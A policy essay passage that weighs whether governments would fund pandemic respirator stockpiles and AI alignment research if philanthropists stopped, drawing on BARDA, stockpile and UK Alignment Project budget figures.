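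Preparing for an unknown pathogen gets less support. BARDA has a budget line for "Disease X", a placeholder name for a disease that nobody has identified yet. It received $10 million in 2026, about 1 per cent of BARDA's budget, and the 2027 request includes no money for it. These figures somewhat understate the effort, because other BARDA work would also help against a new pathogen. BARDA pays for treatments meant to work against many threats, and has started a project on tests that sequence all the genetic material in a sample.

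They are still medicines and tests, not clean air for an office or a power station. So most federal money goes to the part of the four pillars plan that Snyder-Beattie left out of his price. No obvious programme would pay for the parts he included, which weakens the idea that the public could simply take over the funding. The claim that donors are duplicating public work is also weaker, since the respirators would protect people until the medicines BARDA is already developing are ready.

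The stockpile holds protective equipment, but recent decisions don't suggest this equipment is a priority. In the 2025 fiscal year, ASPR closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and one for ultra-cold goods, which freed about $86 million over two years for other projects. The $86 million would pay for about a sixth of the plan's respirators.

### The masks of 2020 and the problem of upkeep

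In March 2020, the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 respirators and another 5 million that had expired. Officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. The government had handed out tens of millions from the stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had mostly not replaced them.

The Hoover Institution's report calls the pattern of US biodefence funding "react and forget". After the anthrax letters, spending rose from roughly $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002 and nearly $8 billion in 2005. Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry lobby, notes that Congress first funded BioShield with $5.6 billion for ten years so that companies could count on a buyer. Congress now sets BioShield's budget each year.

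But the regular budgets have stayed roughly flat after inflation since COVID-19. From 2023 to 2026, BARDA's went from $950 million to $1,050 million, and the stockpile's went from $965 million to $1,000 million. The masks ran out because nobody replaced them, and a flat budget doesn't prevent such shortages when the list of products to replace keeps growing. For 2027, the stockpile's managers plan to replace only the "highest priority" products as they expire.

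ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates what US agencies would need for a wide range of threats. CIDRAP reports that BARDA's part for 2027 is $13.7 billion. The president's request for BARDA and BioShield that year, excluding staff costs, is $1.38 billion, about a tenth as much. ASPR warns in its cover letter that the estimate isn't a request, and agencies have every reason to estimate their needs generously. Even so, the gap suggests that respirators would have to compete with many programmes that already have supporters.

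Political hostility is another problem, though it comes more from the executive branch than from Congress, which rejected most of the proposed cuts. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled $500 million of BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines. Fierce Biotech's *White House floats 12.5% budget cut for HHS in FY2027* reports that the administration also froze or ended thousands of NIH grants, although Congress rejected its proposed cuts to the agency. In late September 2026, Trump proposed cancelling another $810 million so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress could act. The largest part was for refugees, but the same method would work on a respirator order.

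Senators are trying to stop some of this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* tells agencies to report every month on grants whose scheduled renewal is more than 14 days late. Wearing a mask became a sign of political identity during the pandemic, so filters in a ventilation system may be easier to defend in an election campaign than masks.

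Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose protecting some of the money in advance. Their report from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Deterrence by Resilience*, calls on Congress to create a trust fund for early warning, with money committed for several years, matching grants for states and extra funding that starts automatically in an emergency. The fund would cover detection and testing, but not respirators. Like Snyder-Beattie, they hope good defences will discourage attackers, but they think denying attackers success is increasingly insufficient on its own.

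Public money is also slow. If advocates persuaded Congress to add respirators to the fiscal 2028 budget, the money could arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, three months before the deadline Snyder-Beattie chose. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't count on public money arriving in time.

### Paying first so that governments pay later

A middle position is for philanthropists to pay for testing, advocacy and small first stockpiles, and for governments to buy the rest. Testing could show, for instance, whether power-station workers can wear a respirator through a full shift. Advocates would then tell officials the results and help them write a budget line.

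The arithmetic looks very favourable. Suppose a donor spends $5 million on a campaign for a $500 million purchase. If a public dollar spent on respirators does as much good as a donor's dollar, the campaign breaks even once it raises the chance of the purchase by one percentage point:

increase in probability needed = cost of campaign ÷ size of purchase

The calculation leaves out two drawbacks. If Congress takes the $500 million from vaccines, the loss of vaccines offsets some of the benefit of the respirators, so the campaign might need to add two or three points instead of one. And if a donor buys the first million respirators, officials may conclude that somebody else is handling the problem.

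Lobbying also often achieves little. For 2026, the Alliance for Biosecurity asked Congress for $1.4 billion for BARDA, $1 billion for BioShield and $1.59 billion for the stockpile, about $1.17 billion more in total than the three programmes already received. Congress added $80 million, or 7 per cent of the requested increase, and might have done so without the lobbying. The Alliance's members want to sell countermeasures, so a campaign with no commercial interest might be more credible, but it would have less support from the industry.

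State governments may be an easier target. The Trump administration wants states to hold more of their own supplies, and in June 2025 ASPR published guidance on how to build a stockpile. ASPR then consulted 614 state, local and tribal partners and met with groups of states that want to stockpile together. A state with a thirtieth of the country's population would need about a million of the plan's respirators, costing up to $17 million. A donor could pay for the first state's stockpile, and officials there could then tell other states how it went.

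The Gates Foundation did something similar when it pledged $750 million to start Gavi, an alliance that buys childhood vaccines for poor countries. Governments now provide most of Gavi's money. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), a summary by a health-policy organisation, shows that the Senate committee's bill still funds Gavi, as well as CEPI, which develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. But Gavi could show that its vaccines had saved children's lives. A donor who funded a respirator stockpile couldn't show that before a pandemic, and would have to rely on laboratory tests and exercises for evidence.

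The closest case within biosecurity is DNA screening, a form of prevention. Non-profits such as SecureDNA built screening tools, and in 2024 the government told researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In 2025, the Trump administration ordered a replacement for this rule within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Advocates had lost the rule within about a year of winning it. The largest DNA companies screen anyway, and in early 2026 senators were considering a bill to make screening mandatory. A stockpile is harder to undo than a rule, because the respirators stay in the warehouse when the policy changes, at least until they expire.

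### Companies that need a public buyer

Private investors have invested in biodefence, but they too are mostly waiting for government money. Valthos, which raised $30 million, wants to do for biosecurity what the software company Palantir did for counter-terrorism. Red Queen Bio raised $15 million to design treatments against bioterrorism, and Aclid raised $4 million for DNA screening software. OpenAI invested in Valthos and Red Queen Bio, and the venture-capital firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund also backed Valthos. The three rounds total $49 million, less than 6 per cent of one year's BioShield budget.

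The first two companies' most likely customers are BARDA, the CDC and the defence and security departments, so the yearly fights over those budgets matter a lot. Palantir built its government business while homeland security spending rose from $16 billion to $69 billion after the 2001 attacks, but biodefence spending isn't rising like that. An attack might change this, though the money might then go to defences against whatever caused the last disaster. After 2001, for example, the anthrax vaccine's maker, Emergent BioSolutions, won contracts worth $1.6 billion, $1.25 billion and $911 million.

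Aclid depends less on federal purchases because it can sell to the companies that make DNA. Its market would still grow if Congress required screening, since smaller DNA companies have little reason to pay for it now.

BARDA does help young companies directly. Its network of start-up hubs supported more than 60 of them in 2025 and launched a $100 million prize for new antivirals, twice what the three companies raised. This support could sustain a business until a large order arrives, if the next budget doesn't cut it.

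Most of the venture money would not otherwise have gone to alignment research. An investor who turned down Valthos would look for another company that might make a profit, and alignment institutes don't sell shares. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it employs safety researchers and could have hired more with the same money.

### Public money for alignment

Alignment research would also benefit people who don't pay for it, since anyone can use a published method for making AI systems safer. So one can again ask whether governments would fund it if philanthropists stopped.

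Governments have so far paid very little for alignment research. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research grants. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined its backers, the fund had grown to about £27 million (roughly $36 million), some of it from companies and charities. That is about 1 per cent of the 2026 budget for ASPR's four programmes. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times as large as the whole fund.

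Current US proposals focus more on testing than on alignment. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a federal body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to set standards for safety tests of advanced AI models. Their main worry is that people might use those models to make biological weapons. Such tests can keep a dangerous model off the market, but they don't fund research into making AI systems pursue the right goals.

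This supports the objection. If donors stopped funding respirators, the managers of the $11.9 billion stockpile might buy some, but there is no comparable public programme for alignment research. AI companies would still pay for some of that research because they want products that follow instructions, but they have less reason to pay for work that mostly benefits their competitors or slows a release.

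Public alignment funding is also cheap to increase because it starts so low. Doubling the Alignment Project would cost about as much as the $35 million that Congress added to BARDA's budget in 2026. A donor with $5 million for advocacy could therefore spend it on a campaign for public alignment grants instead of one for respirators. The same policy staff could often run either campaign, and both would require meetings with some of the same officials. For donors who plan to pay first and let governments pay later, biosecurity competes with alignment most directly in advocacy.
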